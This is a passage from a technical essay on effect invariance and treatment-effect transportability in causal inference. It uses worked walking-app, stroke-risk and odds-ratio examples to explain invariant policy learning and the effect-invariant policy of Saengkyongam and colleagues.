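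A third environment could have yet another outcome level. With e = 3 in the same equations, the mean outcome without treatment would be 6 + 1.3x. The effect would still be 1 + x, so the best rule would not change. Its gain would rise to 1.82 because X would vary more, making large benefits and large losses from treatment more common, and the rule would secure the benefits while avoiding the losses. The covariate records would be enough to calculate this gain, again assuming the same effect, but not the intercept of 6.

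Saengkyongam and colleagues also tested both conditions on a sample from the two-environment model, conditioning on X. The faster of the two ICP tests gave a p-value of 0.01 for full invariance, and one of their own tests gave 0.64 for effect invariance. At the 5% level, the tests reject full invariance but not effect invariance, which agrees with the calculations. The rejection is unsurprising because the gap of 4 + x is usually large compared with the outcome's standard deviation given X and T, which is about 1.2. The p-value of 0.64 would be weak evidence by itself, since a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference in effects, but we know from the equations that the effects are the same here.

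### Full invariance in recent work

Several recent methods, Patel's among them, still assume full invariance. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) calls it the standard premise of invariant prediction and uses it to motivate its method, although its guarantees do not depend on it. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict outcomes under different treatments, but requires the whole distribution of each potential outcome given some features to be the same across environments. The model above violates that condition for every choice of features, by the same argument that rules out IRM. By contrast, *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) calls invariance of the whole distribution overly restrictive in practice and requires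 only one component of that distribution to be stable.

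## What effect invariance requires and when it holds

Effect invariance is a property of a set of covariates relative to a set of environments. Let S be a subset of the covariates, and let mₑ(x_S, t) be the mean outcome in environment e among units with X_S = x_S if all of them received treatment t. With a baseline treatment t₀, such as sending no prompt, the CATE given S is

τₑ(x_S, t) = mₑ(x_S, t) − mₑ(x_S, t₀).

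Saengkyongam and colleagues call S effect-invariant with respect to a set of environments if, for every two environments e and e′ in it,

τₑ(x_S, t) = τₑ′(x_S, t) for every x_S and t.

Location is effect-invariant for the environments Ann, Ben and Cara, but not if Dev is included. The empty set is effect-invariant for Ben and Cara, but not for Ann and Ben, whose average effects are 4 and 46 steps.

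Whether the effects are invariant doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. The effect of t relative to another baseline t₁ is τₑ(x_S, t) − τₑ(x_S, t₁), so if the effects relative to t₀ agree across environments, those relative to t₁ do too.

The phrase "if all of them received treatment t" matters when S leaves out a covariate that the policy uses. Suppose the app prompts Ben 90% of the time at home and 10% of the time at work, and we ignore location. Most prompted moments are then at home, where Ben walks less. Ben's mean is 261 steps after a prompt and 269 without one, a difference of −8, although prompting at every opportunity would add 46. Dividing each moment's weight by the probability of the treatment Ben received corrects the error.

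### Splitting the mean outcome

An equivalent condition concerns the mean outcome. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that S is effect-invariant exactly when there are functions ψ and ν such that, in every environment considered,

mₑ(x_S, t) = ψ(x_S, t) + ν(x_S, e), with ψ(x_S, t₀) = 0.

Only the function ψ can vary with the treatment, and only the main effect ν can vary with the environment.

The proof is short. If S is effect-invariant, let ψ be the common effect and let ν be the mean outcome under the baseline, mₑ(x_S, t₀). Their sum is mₑ(x_S, t), and ψ is zero at t₀ because the baseline has no effect relative to itself. Conversely, if such a split exists, then

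τₑ(x_S, t) = [ψ(x_S, t) + ν(x_S, e)] − [ψ(x_S, t₀) + ν(x_S, e)] = ψ(x_S, t),

which does not depend on e.

We can write the mean outcome in any single environment as a baseline plus an effect, so effect invariance is a constraint only because it requires the same effect ψ in every environment. In the two-environment model of the previous section, the effect ψ is t(1 + x) and the baseline ν is 2e + x + ex/2.

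ν can be any function of the covariates and the environment, so an environment may raise the outcome by 300 steps everywhere, or by more at work than at home, but it has to add the same amount with and without treatment. A user who took twice as many steps as Ben in every cell would have effects of +120 and −20, so location would not be effect-invariant for the two users, even though their ratios of prompted to unprompted steps would be the same.

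### Stronger and weaker conditions

Effect invariance is one of four conditions that compare environments at the same covariate values. The table lists them from strongest to weakest. Each condition implies the one below it, because a distribution determines its mean, the means determine the effects, and the effects determine which treatment is best.

| What is the same in every environment, given X_S | What covariate records from a new environment then tell us | Users who meet this condition but not the one above |
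|---|---|---|
| Outcome distribution under each treatment | The full range of outcomes under any policy based on X_S | – |
| Mean outcome under each treatment | The mean outcome under any such policy | Ben and Eve |
| Treatment effect | The gain of any such policy over the baseline | Ben and Cara |
| Best treatment | Which such policy is best, but not its gain | Ben and Finn |

Eve has the same mean step counts as Ben in every cell. But at home without a prompt, Ben always takes between 150 and 250 steps, while Eve takes none half of the time and 400 the other half. A model of Ben's means also predicts Eve's, but a forecast based on Ben's step counts would be wrong about how often Eve sits still for half an hour. Finn gains 5 steps from a prompt at home and loses 40 from one at work. Prompting only at home is the best location-based rule for both Ben and Finn, but Ben gains twelve times as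 many steps per prompt.

ICP looks for the same outcome distribution across environments, and IRM's constraint under squared loss requires the same mean. Research on applying trial results to new patient populations also distinguishes between these conditions. *One-Step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates* (2022) notes that equal effects given the covariates would be enough to find the average effect in the new population, but it assumes equal outcome distributions to estimate other features of the outcomes there. *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) proves that, with equal effects alone, the data identify the average effect in the new population but not the mean outcome under either treatment. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population* (2022) describes the assumption of equal effects as most useful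 when equal means are implausible.

A small amount of outcome data can supply the missing outcome level. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) covers measures of effect that depend on the outcome level as well as the difference. Estimating these measures under the weaker assumption requires outcomes from untreated people in the new population, which are available if nobody there has received the treatment yet. For Cara, we could add the gain from prompting only at home to the average step count without prompts.

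### When only the best treatment is stable

If the goal is to choose a treatment, it may seem enough for the best treatment to be the same in every environment. In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) build a learning method on a similar idea, which they call invariant action prediction. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trains with red and green keys and is then tested with keys of other colours, such as grey. The method searches for a representation of the robot's observations on which a single policy is optimal in all training environments. This is IRM's constraint with a policy in place of a predictor. The training environments may differ in any way that leaves the optimal actions unchanged, including in the size of the rewards for those actions.

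Saengkyongam and colleagues define argmax-invariance, which requires the treatment with the largest effect given X_S to be the same in every environment. This is enough to find the best rule for one fixed covariate set, but choosing between covariate sets also requires knowing how much each rule gains.

Suppose two users each split their time equally between home and work, and their time at each place equally between morning and evening. The effect of a prompt is the sum of a location part, which is +a at home and −a at work, and a time part, which is +b in the morning and −b in the evening.

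| User | a | b | Gain from prompting only at home | Gain from prompting only in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Second | 10 | 40 | 5 | 20 |

For both users, the best rule based on location alone is to prompt at home, and the best rule based on time alone is to prompt in the morning. Each covariate therefore satisfies argmax-invariance on its own, but the two together do not, because a prompt at home in the evening adds 30 steps for the first user and removes 30 for the second. The app has to choose between these two rules, and the one that is better for the first user gives the second user only a quarter of the gain from the other. Covariate records cannot help it choose, because they look the same for both users. If each covariate were effect-invariant, a and b would be the same for everyone, and the records would be enough to calculate the gain from each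 rule.

Saengkyongam and colleagues choose between covariate sets by comparing gains in this way, and they note that argmax-invariance is too weak for their guarantees. The size of the effect also matters if treatment has a downside, since interrupting someone may be worthwhile for 60 extra steps but not for 5.

### A structural model that makes effects stable

The definition does not explain why an effect would be the same in different environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues give one class of structural equations in which it is. The environment may change the equations for X and U freely, and the policy chooses T from X. The outcome is

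Y := f(X_A, U_B, T) + gₑ(X, U, ε).

Here X_A and U_B are the observed and hidden variables that enter f alongside the treatment. Saengkyongam and colleagues call them policy-relevant parents, and in the journal version of their paper they advise including as few of the observed ones as possible, so these variables are essentially the effect modifiers. The function f is the same in every environment. gₑ can change completely between environments, but it cannot depend on the treatment.

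In this model, X_A is effect-invariant if two conditions hold:

- In every environment, the hidden effect modifiers U_B are independent of the observed ones, X_A.
- U_B has the same distribution in every environment.

To see why, take the mean outcome given X_A = x under treatment t:

mₑ(x, t) = Eₑ[f(x, U_B, t) | X_A = x] + Eₑ[gₑ(X, U, ε) | X_A = x].

By independence, we can drop the condition X_A = x from the first term. Since U_B has the same distribution everywhere, we can also drop the subscript e, which leaves E[f(x, U_B, t)]. The second term does not depend on t, so it cancels when we subtract the baseline. The effect is then

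τ(x, t) = E[f(x, U_B, t) − f(x, U_B, t₀)]

in every environment.

Each condition can fail in the earlier example, where a prompt at home added 80 steps for a rested user and none for a tired one. The second condition fails if two users are rested for different shares of the time. The first fails if rest depends on location. Suppose two users each spend half their time at home and half at work. One is rested for 75% of their time at home and 25% of their time at work, and the other has the reverse pattern. Both are rested half of the time overall, but a prompt at home adds an average of 60 steps for the first user and 20 for the second.

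These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If both users were rested 75% of the time at home and 25% at work, independence would fail for both, but they would still have the same effect at home, 60. Invariance depends on the distribution of the hidden modifiers given the observed ones. However, a shared pattern of dependence may not last. If people stay at home because they are rested, a new job that dictates where they spend the day will also change how often they are rested at home.

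Neither condition applies to hidden variables that enter only gₑ, so the effect stayed the same in the two-environment model even though the relation between X and U changed sign. This is a major difference from the earlier paper on invariant policy learning, in which Saengkyongam and colleagues required the whole outcome distribution to be stable. Under that requirement, a covariate could break invariance by being related to any hidden cause of the outcome, whereas for effect invariance only its relation to hidden effect modifiers matters.

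The model's restrictive assumption is that f stays the same. If prompts work differently for Dev than for Ben even when all the effect modifiers, observed and hidden, are the same, then f has changed, and the prompts' effects on them could be equal only by coincidence. The model also excludes an environment that multiplies the whole outcome, because the multiplier would apply to the treatment effect too.

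### Adding or dropping a covariate

More covariates do not necessarily make an effect more stable, and neither do fewer. The following equations simplify an example from Saengkyongam and colleagues:

X₁ := c·U + noise
X₂ := μ + noise
Y := T·(1 + 0.5X₂ + 0.5U) + gₑ(X₁, X₂, U, noise)

U and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The environment determines c, μ and gₑ. In the walking app, U could be how rested the user is, X₁ how active they have been today, and X₂ how much free time they have, each compared with an average day. A user with c = 1 is more active on days when they are rested, while a user with c = −1 is less active on those days.

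Saengkyongam and colleagues draw such models as a graph with two nodes for the outcome, Y_f and Y_g, one for each part of its equation. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a square node represents the environment. An ordinary causal graph of the same model would have a single node for Y and an arrow into it from the environment, which indicates that full invariance may fail. In the split graph, the arrow from the environment goes to Y_g, and the arrow from the treatment goes to Y_f.

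To apply the two conditions, we look at the arrows into Y_f, which come from T, X₂ and U. No arrow runs from the environment to U, so U has the same distribution in every environment. Nothing connects U to X₂ either, so the two are independent and {X₂} is effect-invariant. However, an arrow runs from U to X₁, and the environment changes how strongly X₁ depends on U. The graph is only an aid to reasoning, since the definition does not require one and Saengkyongam and colleagues test for effect invariance directly from data.

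Environment A has c = 1 and μ = 0, and environment B has c = −1 and μ = −4. To calculate the effects, we need the mean of U given X₁, which is c·x₁/(c² + 1) by the same regression formula as before. This mean is x₁/2 in environment A and −x₁/2 in environment B.

| Covariates used | Effect in A | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ | 1 + 0.5x₂ | 1 + 0.5x₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₁ | 1 + 0.5x₂ − 0.25x₁ |
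| X₁ | 1 + 0.25x₁ | −1 − 0.25x₁ |
| None | 1 | −1 |

Conditioning on X₁ as well as X₂ breaks effect invariance, because X₁ is a proxy for rest in A and for tiredness in B. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, the treatment effect is 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. Both numbers are correct causal effects, because X₁ comes before the treatment and does not modify the effect, which makes it a valid covariate to condition on within either environment.

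Dropping X₂ breaks effect invariance for a different reason. The effect given a smaller set of covariates is the average of the effect given the larger set, weighted by how often each value of the dropped covariates occurs in that environment. The average of 1 + 0.5X₂ is 1 in A, where X₂ has mean 0, and −1 in B, where it has mean −4. Someone who relied on the average effect in A would treat everyone, which would harm the average person in B. This is ordinary covariate shift, as with Ann and Ben, and keeping X₂ solves it.

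If μ were the same in both environments, dropping X₂ would not harm stability, but the resulting rule would be less precise. This is the case in the original example, where X₂ has mean zero in every environment. The average effect there is always 1, so the empty set is also effect-invariant, although Saengkyongam and colleagues describe {X₂} as the only effect-invariant set.

The calculation for {X₂} also contains a misprint. It multiplies 1 + 0.5X₂ by an indicator that equals 1 when t = t₀, which would give the effect to the baseline treatment, but the indicator should equal 1 when t ≠ t₀, as in the proof of the general result. The journal version repeats the misprint and also moves the main effect of X₂ into ψ, which is then not zero at the baseline. ψ should contain only the treatment effect, 1 + 0.5X₂, and ν should contain everything else. The conclusion that {X₂} is effect-invariant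 still holds.

The definition requires exact equality, which can rule out useful covariates. If c were 0.9 in one environment and 1 in another, the coefficient on x₁ in the effect would be 0.249 in the first and 0.250 in the second. The set {X₁, X₂} would not be effect-invariant, but ignoring X₁ would discard information about how well treatment works that barely changes between environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge this and say such covariates are worth using when their relation to the hidden modifier is similar in every environment.

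## Why the choice between differences and ratios matters

Effect invariance is a condition on differences, so it fails for Ben and a user who takes twice as many steps in every cell. But a prompt at home multiplies both users' steps by 1.3, so the effect measured as a ratio is the same for both.

Let b be the mean outcome without treatment at given covariate values, and let r be the ratio of the mean outcome with treatment to the mean without it. The difference is then

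b·r − b = b(r − 1).

If the ratio r is the same in two environments and is not 1, the difference, b(r − 1), changes whenever the mean outcome without treatment, b, does. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) shows that a trial population and a new population can have both the same ratio and the same difference only if the treatment has no average effect or the mean outcome without treatment is the same in both. If b′ is that mean in the new population, then b(r − 1) = b′(r − 1), so either r = 1 or b = b′.

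Taking logarithms turns a multiplier into a shift. The user who always takes twice as many steps as Ben therefore has the same treatment effects as Ben on the mean logarithm of steps, as long as no step count is zero. But a rule that maximises the mean logarithm may not maximise the mean. If a prompt changed a steady 100 steps to either 40 or 200 with equal probability, it would raise the mean to 120 but lower the mean logarithm.

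### When equal ratios call for different treatment

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with data on blood-pressure drugs and strokes over five years. The figures come from *The number needed to treat* (Cook and Sackett, 1995).

| Hypertension | Stroke risk, untreated | Stroke risk, treated | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Patients treated per stroke prevented |
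|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.006 | 167 |
| Moderate | 20% | 12% | 0.6 | −0.080 | 13 |

For a binary outcome, the CATE is the risk difference. If only strokes matter, it is best to treat both groups. But suppose the side effects and expense of the drugs are as bad as 0.02 strokes per patient. Treatment then has a net benefit of 0.06 strokes per patient in the moderate group and a net harm of 0.014 in the mild group. With a risk ratio of 0.6, treatment reduces risk by 0.4 times the baseline risk (the risk without treatment), so it is worthwhile only if the baseline risk is above 0.02 / 0.4, or 5%.

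A stable ratio guarantees less than effect invariance. If the mean outcomes are positive, a stable ratio for every treatment implies argmax-invariance, because multiplying all the means by the same positive number does not change their order. But the gain from a treatment also depends on the baseline, which covariate records from a new environment do not contain.

Outcomes from untreated people can fill this gap. Cook and Sackett scale the result to the individual patient. If patients had half the baseline risk of the moderate group, doctors would have to treat 25 of them to prevent one stroke. Dahabreh and colleagues do the same for a whole population. They multiply each person's expected outcome without treatment by the trial's ratio for people with the same covariates, then average the results. If some people in the new population already receive the treatment, the untreated people must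 be comparable to treated people with the same recorded covariates. This may require more covariates than the ratio depends on.

### Averaging effects over groups

Applying an effect to a new population usually means averaging the effects in its subgroups. Colnet and colleagues call a measure collapsible if the whole population's effect is always a weighted average of the subgroup effects, with positive weights that depend only on the covariates and the outcomes without treatment. For the difference, the weights are each subgroup's share of the population. For the risk ratio, they are each subgroup's share of the events that would occur without treatment.

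The odds ratio is not collapsible. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without treatment. Colnet and colleagues give an invented trial in which the drug makes the event more likely:

| Group | People in each arm | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
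|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 20% | 60% | 40 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Men | 1,000 | 0.6% | 3.5% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 1,100 | 2.4% | 8.6% | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

(They print the reciprocals of the odds ratios, such as 0.26 for 3.9, but this does not affect the argument.)

The odds ratio is 6 for both women and men but 3.9 for everyone together. This happens because odds are not proportional to risks, so averaging the risks and then computing an odds ratio gives a different answer from averaging the odds ratios. The difference is not due to confounding, since both arms contain the same mix of women and men.

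This makes a population's odds ratio hard to apply to another population. If 90% of the population were women and the risks within each sex stayed the same, the overall odds ratio would be 5.4. The population's odds ratio changes with the share of women, even though the odds ratio is the same for both sexes. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) describes this problem for purely prognostic covariates, which affect the outcome but do not modify the effect. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) describes the same problem for hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur with and without treatment.

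Colnet and colleagues conclude that only collapsible measures can be carried over from subgroup effects. Boughdiri and colleagues show that the odds ratio can be carried over too if we know the baseline risks in the new population, because we can then average risks rather than odds ratios. For women, the odds without the drug are 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 6 gives odds of 1.5, which is a risk of 60%. The same calculation for men gives a risk of 3.5%. In the population that is 90% women, the average risk is then 18% without the drug and 54% with it, which gives the overall odds ratio of 5.4.

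### Separating the effect from the baseline

The risk ratio is collapsible, but its average over a population still depends on the baseline risks. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and treatment multiplies the risk by 0.6 in group A and by 0.9 in group B. If the baseline risks are 20% in A and 10% in B, the overall ratio is (12 + 9)/(20 + 10) = 0.7. If the baseline risks are swapped, the overall ratio is (6 + 18)/(10 + 20) = 0.8, even though the group sizes and the risk ratio within each group are the same.

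Differences, by contrast, can be averaged without knowing the baseline risks. If treatment lowers the risk by 5 points in A and 1 point in B, and the groups are the same size, it lowers the overall risk by 3 points whatever the baselines are. Colnet and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaled versions of itself, the difference is the only collapsible measure with this property in general. Their theorem is about averaging, so it is not a reason to expect treatments to have constant differences in practice.

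For yes-or-no outcomes, a constant risk difference is sometimes impossible. A treatment that lowers risk by 8 points in one population cannot do so in another where the baseline risk is 1.5%. The theorem still holds for such outcomes, but only over baselines where the effect keeps the risk between 0 and 1. Constant risk ratios are also sometimes impossible, since a risk of 60% cannot double. *Efficient estimation of the target population average treatment effect from multi-source data* (2024) points out that the odds ratio avoids these constraints, because applying any positive odds ratio to any baseline risk gives a valid risk. However, the odds ratio is not collapsible.

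Some mechanisms make a ratio the natural measure. Colnet and colleagues use Russian roulette as an example. Suppose researchers force some people to play once and then count deaths over the next 28 days. If b is a person's risk of dying from other causes in that time, the risk for a player is

b + (1 − b)/6,

because the game can only add a death among people who would otherwise have survived.

| Risk of death without playing | Risk with playing | Difference (points) | Risk ratio for death | Ratio for survival |
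|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5% | 16.5 | 17.5 | 5/6 |
| 50% | 58.3% | 8.3 | 1.17 | 5/6 |

The gun works identically in both rows, but only the survival ratio is the same.

Mindel Sheps proposed the general rule in 1958. If a treatment only causes events, the survival ratio is 1 minus the share of people it harms among those who would otherwise have escaped the event. If it only prevents events, the risk ratio is 1 minus the share of would-be events that it prevents. In each case, the ratio is stable if the share is. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), by Huitfeldt and colleagues, sets out biological conditions for this stability. The stroke data fit drugs that prevent 40% of strokes in both groups and cause none, but also drugs that cause a few strokes and prevent more than 40%. When a treatment both causes and prevents events, the data do not determine the two shares separately,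 and neither ratio has this simple interpretation.

The choice of ratio can change a medical decision. *Count the living or the dead?* (2023), a blog post, considers a treatment that raised the risk of thrombosis from 1% to 2% in a study, and a patient whose baseline risk is 5%. The patient's predicted risk with treatment depends on what we hold constant:

- The risk ratio of 2 gives 10%.
- The odds ratio of 2.02 gives 9.6%.
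- The ratio for avoiding thrombosis, 0.98/0.99, gives 6%.

Holding the difference of 1 percentage point constant also gives 6%. If the treatment never prevents a thrombosis, Sheps's rule favours the ratio of the probabilities of avoiding one, which puts the patient's added risk at about 1 percentage point rather than 5.

### Which covariates have to be measured

There are two ways to carry a result to a new population with a different covariate distribution. One is to carry over the expected outcomes with and without treatment, and the other is to carry over the effects. Colnet and colleagues prove what each requires:

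- Carrying over expected outcomes is possible with every shifted covariate that affects either the baseline or the effect. A shifted covariate is one whose distribution differs between the populations.
- Carrying over the average difference is possible with only the shifted effect modifiers.

Both results assume that the new population contains no covariate values absent from the old one, and that the unshifted covariates are independent of the shifted ones. For example, suppose the walking app could record four independent covariates, and steps followed this equation:

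Y := 200 + 100·Work − 80·Rain + T·(40 − 70·Work + 40·Morning) + noise.

Work, Rain and Morning are each 1 or 0. The fourth covariate, phone colour, affects nothing.

| Covariate | Share, old users | Share, new users | Needed to carry over expected steps | Needed to carry over the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At work | 50% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Rain | 20% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Morning | 50% | 50% | No | No |
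| Red phone | 30% | 70% | No | No |

Suppose we record only location. Among the old users, the average effect of a prompt is +60 steps at home and −10 at work. Reweighting for the new users gives 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 10 = 46, which is correct. The same reweighting predicts 204 steps without prompts and 250 with them, but the true numbers are 172 and 218. Both predictions are 32 steps too high because we ignored the extra rain. This error cancels in the difference but not in the ratio, which comes out at 1.23 instead of 1.27. Recording rain as well would correct both predictions and the ratio.

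Time of day is not needed for the average effect, but it is useful for choosing treatments. At work, a prompt adds 10 steps in the morning and removes 30 later in the day. A rule that uses only location would never prompt at work, so it would miss the morning gain.

Colnet and colleagues ran a simulation with six covariates. Four of them shifted between populations, and two of those four were effect modifiers. Adjusting for those two was enough to carry the difference over to the new population, while every other measure required adjusting for all four. Boughdiri and colleagues found the same cancellation as in the walking example. Their estimators that assume stable expected outcomes still recovered the right difference when only the difference was stable, but the corresponding estimators for the risk ratio and odds ratio failed when only those measures were stable.

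But whether a covariate counts as an effect modifier depends on the scale. In Russian roulette, a poor lifestyle that raises the risk of dying from other causes does not affect the gun, but it modifies the difference because it lowers 1 − b. Carrying over the difference then requires adjusting for every shifted covariate that affects the baseline, so the advantage disappears. A constant survival ratio of 5/6 would carry over without adjusting for any covariates. Colnet and colleagues prove that any collapsible measure carries over in this way if its value is the same at all covariate values in both populations.

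Conditional effects are also hard to estimate from real data, even with the shorter list of covariates. Boughdiri and colleagues applied their methods to tranexamic acid, a drug for patients with brain injuries, using a trial with over 9,000 patients in 29 countries and a French registry of more than 8,000 patients. Because of this difficulty, they reported only the estimates that assume stable expected outcomes given six covariates. These estimates suggested little or no effect on mortality in the French population.

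### Which scale is more stable in practice

Many epidemiologists expect ratios to vary less between populations than differences do. Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason for this to hold in general and recommend judging each case separately. *Targeting relative risk heterogeneity with causal forests* (2023) cites three studies from 1998 to 2002 in which risk ratios carried over most reliably. It also cites two later papers that describe settings where differences or odds ratios are probably more stable.

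Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) made the largest comparison in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*. They reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews, on all three scales. Their main measure was I², the estimated percentage of the variation between studies that sampling error does not explain. I² was zero in 48% of the meta-analyses for differences, compared with about 56% for risk ratios and odds ratios. It was more than one percentage point higher for differences than for ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and more than one point lower in 10% to 15%. The variation was statistically significant for differences but not for ratios in about 10%, and for ratios but not for differences in about 1%.

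This supports the usual view only moderately, because tests are more likely to detect variation in differences than in odds ratios, and I² depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much the effects vary. Zhao and colleagues also used a second measure that does not grow with study size. Its results also supported the usual view, though it becomes unstable when the average effect is close to zero. They present their findings as supporting evidence and do not consider the matter settled.

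These comparisons concern the average effect in each study, whereas effect invariance concerns the effect given covariates. Suppose one stroke trial enrolled 10% of its patients from the moderate group and another enrolled 90%, and the risks in each group were those in the table above. The average differences would be −0.013 and −0.073, and the ratio would be 0.6 in both trials. In a meta-analysis, the differences would vary and the ratio would not, even though the difference within each blood-pressure group was the same in both trials.

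When the ratio is stable, effect invariance can fail only when baseline risk varies among people with the same recorded covariates. If patients with moderate hypertension at another hospital had a 10% baseline risk of stroke and the ratio were still 0.6, the difference there would be −0.04 instead of −0.08. Blood-pressure group would not be effect-invariant unless the hospital also recorded whatever explained its patients' lower risk, such as age.

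## Choosing treatments in an environment with no outcome data

Even if prompts have the same effect on every user given the right covariates, the app still has to turn that effect into a rule for prompting a new user. It can record the new user's location and activity, but it has no data on how that person responds to prompts. Researchers call this task zero-shot generalisation.

### Invariant policy learning

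Saengkyongam and colleagues proposed invariant policy learning for this task in 2021, two years before their paper on effect invariance. The method relies on full invariance and assumes the same outcome equation in every environment. It is designed to find the policy with the highest mean outcome in the worst environment, whether or not that environment has been observed.

Invariance matters here only because some variables are hidden. If the observed covariates x account for every difference in outcomes between environments, each treatment has the same mean outcome at a given x in every environment, so the best treatment at that x is also the same. Ordinary policy learning on the pooled data then finds a policy that is optimal in every environment.

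With a hidden variable U, pooling can fail. Saengkyongam and colleagues give this example:

X₁ := γU + noise
X₂ := α + noise
Y := β₀X₂ + U + noise under treatment 0
Y := β₁X₂ − U + noise under treatment 1

The environment determines γ and α. Suppose β₀ = β₁, and U and the noise in X₁ are standard normal. In an environment with γ = 1, U is probably positive when X₁ is positive, and a positive U favours treatment 0. A rule that assigns treatment 0 when X₁ is positive and treatment 1 otherwise therefore raises the mean outcome by 0.56 compared with giving everyone the same treatment. The same rule lowers the mean outcome by 0.56 in an environment with γ = −1.

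A policy that uses only X₂ avoids this problem, because the distribution of the outcome given X₂ is then the same in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best policy based on a set of covariates with this property does at least as well as the best fixed treatment in every environment. Under further assumptions, no other policy has a higher mean outcome in the worst environment.

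The researchers tested the method on data from 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner, with three dose levels as the possible treatments and four groups of research centres as environments. On the original data, the invariant policy did about as well as policies that ignored the environments. It did better only after the researchers hid two genetic factors and added an artificial covariate whose relation to those factors varied between environments. The advantage then appeared in most of the held-out environments, though in one of them the method failed to exclude the artificial covariate.

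### The effect-invariant policy

Invariant policy learning finds no usable covariates when the environment shifts the outcome directly. The effect-invariant policy of Saengkyongam and colleagues needs only a stable effect. It takes four steps:

1. Find every set of covariates that is effect-invariant across the training environments.
2. For each such set S, pool the training data and estimate the CATE given X_S.
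3. For each S, form the rule that always picks the treatment with the largest estimated effect. With a single treatment and a baseline, this means treating whenever the CATE is positive.
4. Calculate the average gain of each rule over the covariate records from the new environment, and use the rule with the largest gain.

In step 2, the estimator should include a separate main effect for each environment. Otherwise, differences in treatment rates between environments can distort the pooled estimate, as in the two-environment model.

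Step 4 matters when two sets are effect-invariant but their union is not. Suppose the effect of a prompt, in steps, is

20A + 20F + kAF,

where A is the user's recent activity and F is their free time, both relative to an average day. A and F are independent and normal with mean zero, and k varies between users. The effect is 20A given activity alone and 20F given free time alone, so each covariate is effect-invariant by itself. Given both, it depends on k. A rule based on one covariate gains about 8 steps for each unit of that covariate's standard deviation. For a new user with standard deviations of 0.5 for activity and 2 for free time, the gains are 4 and 16 steps, so the app should use free time. It can work this out without a single step count from that user.

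To identify causes, ICP intersects the sets it accepts. The effect-invariant policy needs only one good set, and the covariates in that set do not have to be causes of the outcome.

### What the policy guarantees

The gain of the rule based on S, relative to giving everyone the baseline treatment in the new environment, is

G_S = E_new[max_t τ_S(X_S, t)],

where τ_S is the CATE given X_S and the maximum includes the baseline, whose effect is zero. Saengkyongam and colleagues first prove (their Proposition 9) that the training data and the new covariate records determine which set has the largest G_S, and that its rule has the highest mean outcome in the new environment among all the rules from step 3.

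To prove this, we first note that the data from any training environment determine τ_S once we reweight them by the treatment probabilities, as before. If S is also effect-invariant in the new environment, τ_S is the same there, and the covariate records give the distribution of X_S, so we can calculate G_S. Finally, the mean outcome of any rule is its gain plus the mean outcome under the baseline treatment. That baseline mean is unknown, but it is the same for every rule, so it does not affect their ranking.

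Their main result (Theorem 10) has two parts. One is that the effect-invariant policy does at least as well in the new environment as the best fixed treatment. This follows because an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages:

E_new[max_t τ_S(X_S, t)] ≥ max_t E_new[τ_S(X_S, t)].

For Ben, who is at home 80% of the time, the left side is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48 steps. The right side is 46 steps, the gain from prompting at every opportunity. The guarantee is modest because a policy can beat every fixed treatment and still be far from the best policy for that user.

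The other part concerns the worst case. Several possible environments may have the same covariate distribution as the new one, and we cannot tell them apart from covariate records. Let a policy's worst-case gain be its smallest gain over the baseline treatment in any of these environments. The worst-case mean outcome would be less useful, because the main effect can vary freely and could make the mean outcome very low under every policy. The theorem states that no policy, even one that uses all the covariates, has a larger worst-case gain than the effect-invariant policy.

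This part requires an extra assumption. In at least one of these environments, call it f, the covariates outside some effect-invariant set S° must be useless for improving the choice of treatment:

max_t τ_f(x, t) = max_t τ_S°(x_S°, t) for every x.

The left side uses all the covariates and the right side only those in S°. Let G be the gain of the effect-invariant policy, which is the same in all the environments being compared because they share the covariate distribution and the effect. In f, no policy can gain more than the average of the left side, which equals the gain of the rule based on S°. That gain is at most G, because the set chosen in step 4 has the largest gain. Every policy therefore gains at most G in f, so its worst-case gain is also at most G.

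### When stability does not carry over

Both parts of the theorem assume that every set effect-invariant in training remains so in the new environment. Covariate records alone cannot confirm this. If the app learns from Ann, Ben and Cara and then meets Dev, it will prompt at home and never at work. This lowers Dev's step count by 8 on average, whereas prompting at every opportunity would raise it by 4, so even the theorem's comparison with fixed treatments no longer holds.

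The assumption also covers sets that pass only because the training environments are alike. Suppose the app learns from Ben and Cara, and Ann is the new user. Location and the empty set are both effect-invariant for Ben and Cara, who spend the same share of their time at home. Step 4 then compares these gains:

| Rule | Gain calculated in step 4 | Ann's actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only at home | 12 | 12 |
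| Always prompt | 46 | 4 |

The algorithm chooses to prompt Ann at every opportunity, which gains her 4 steps instead of 12.

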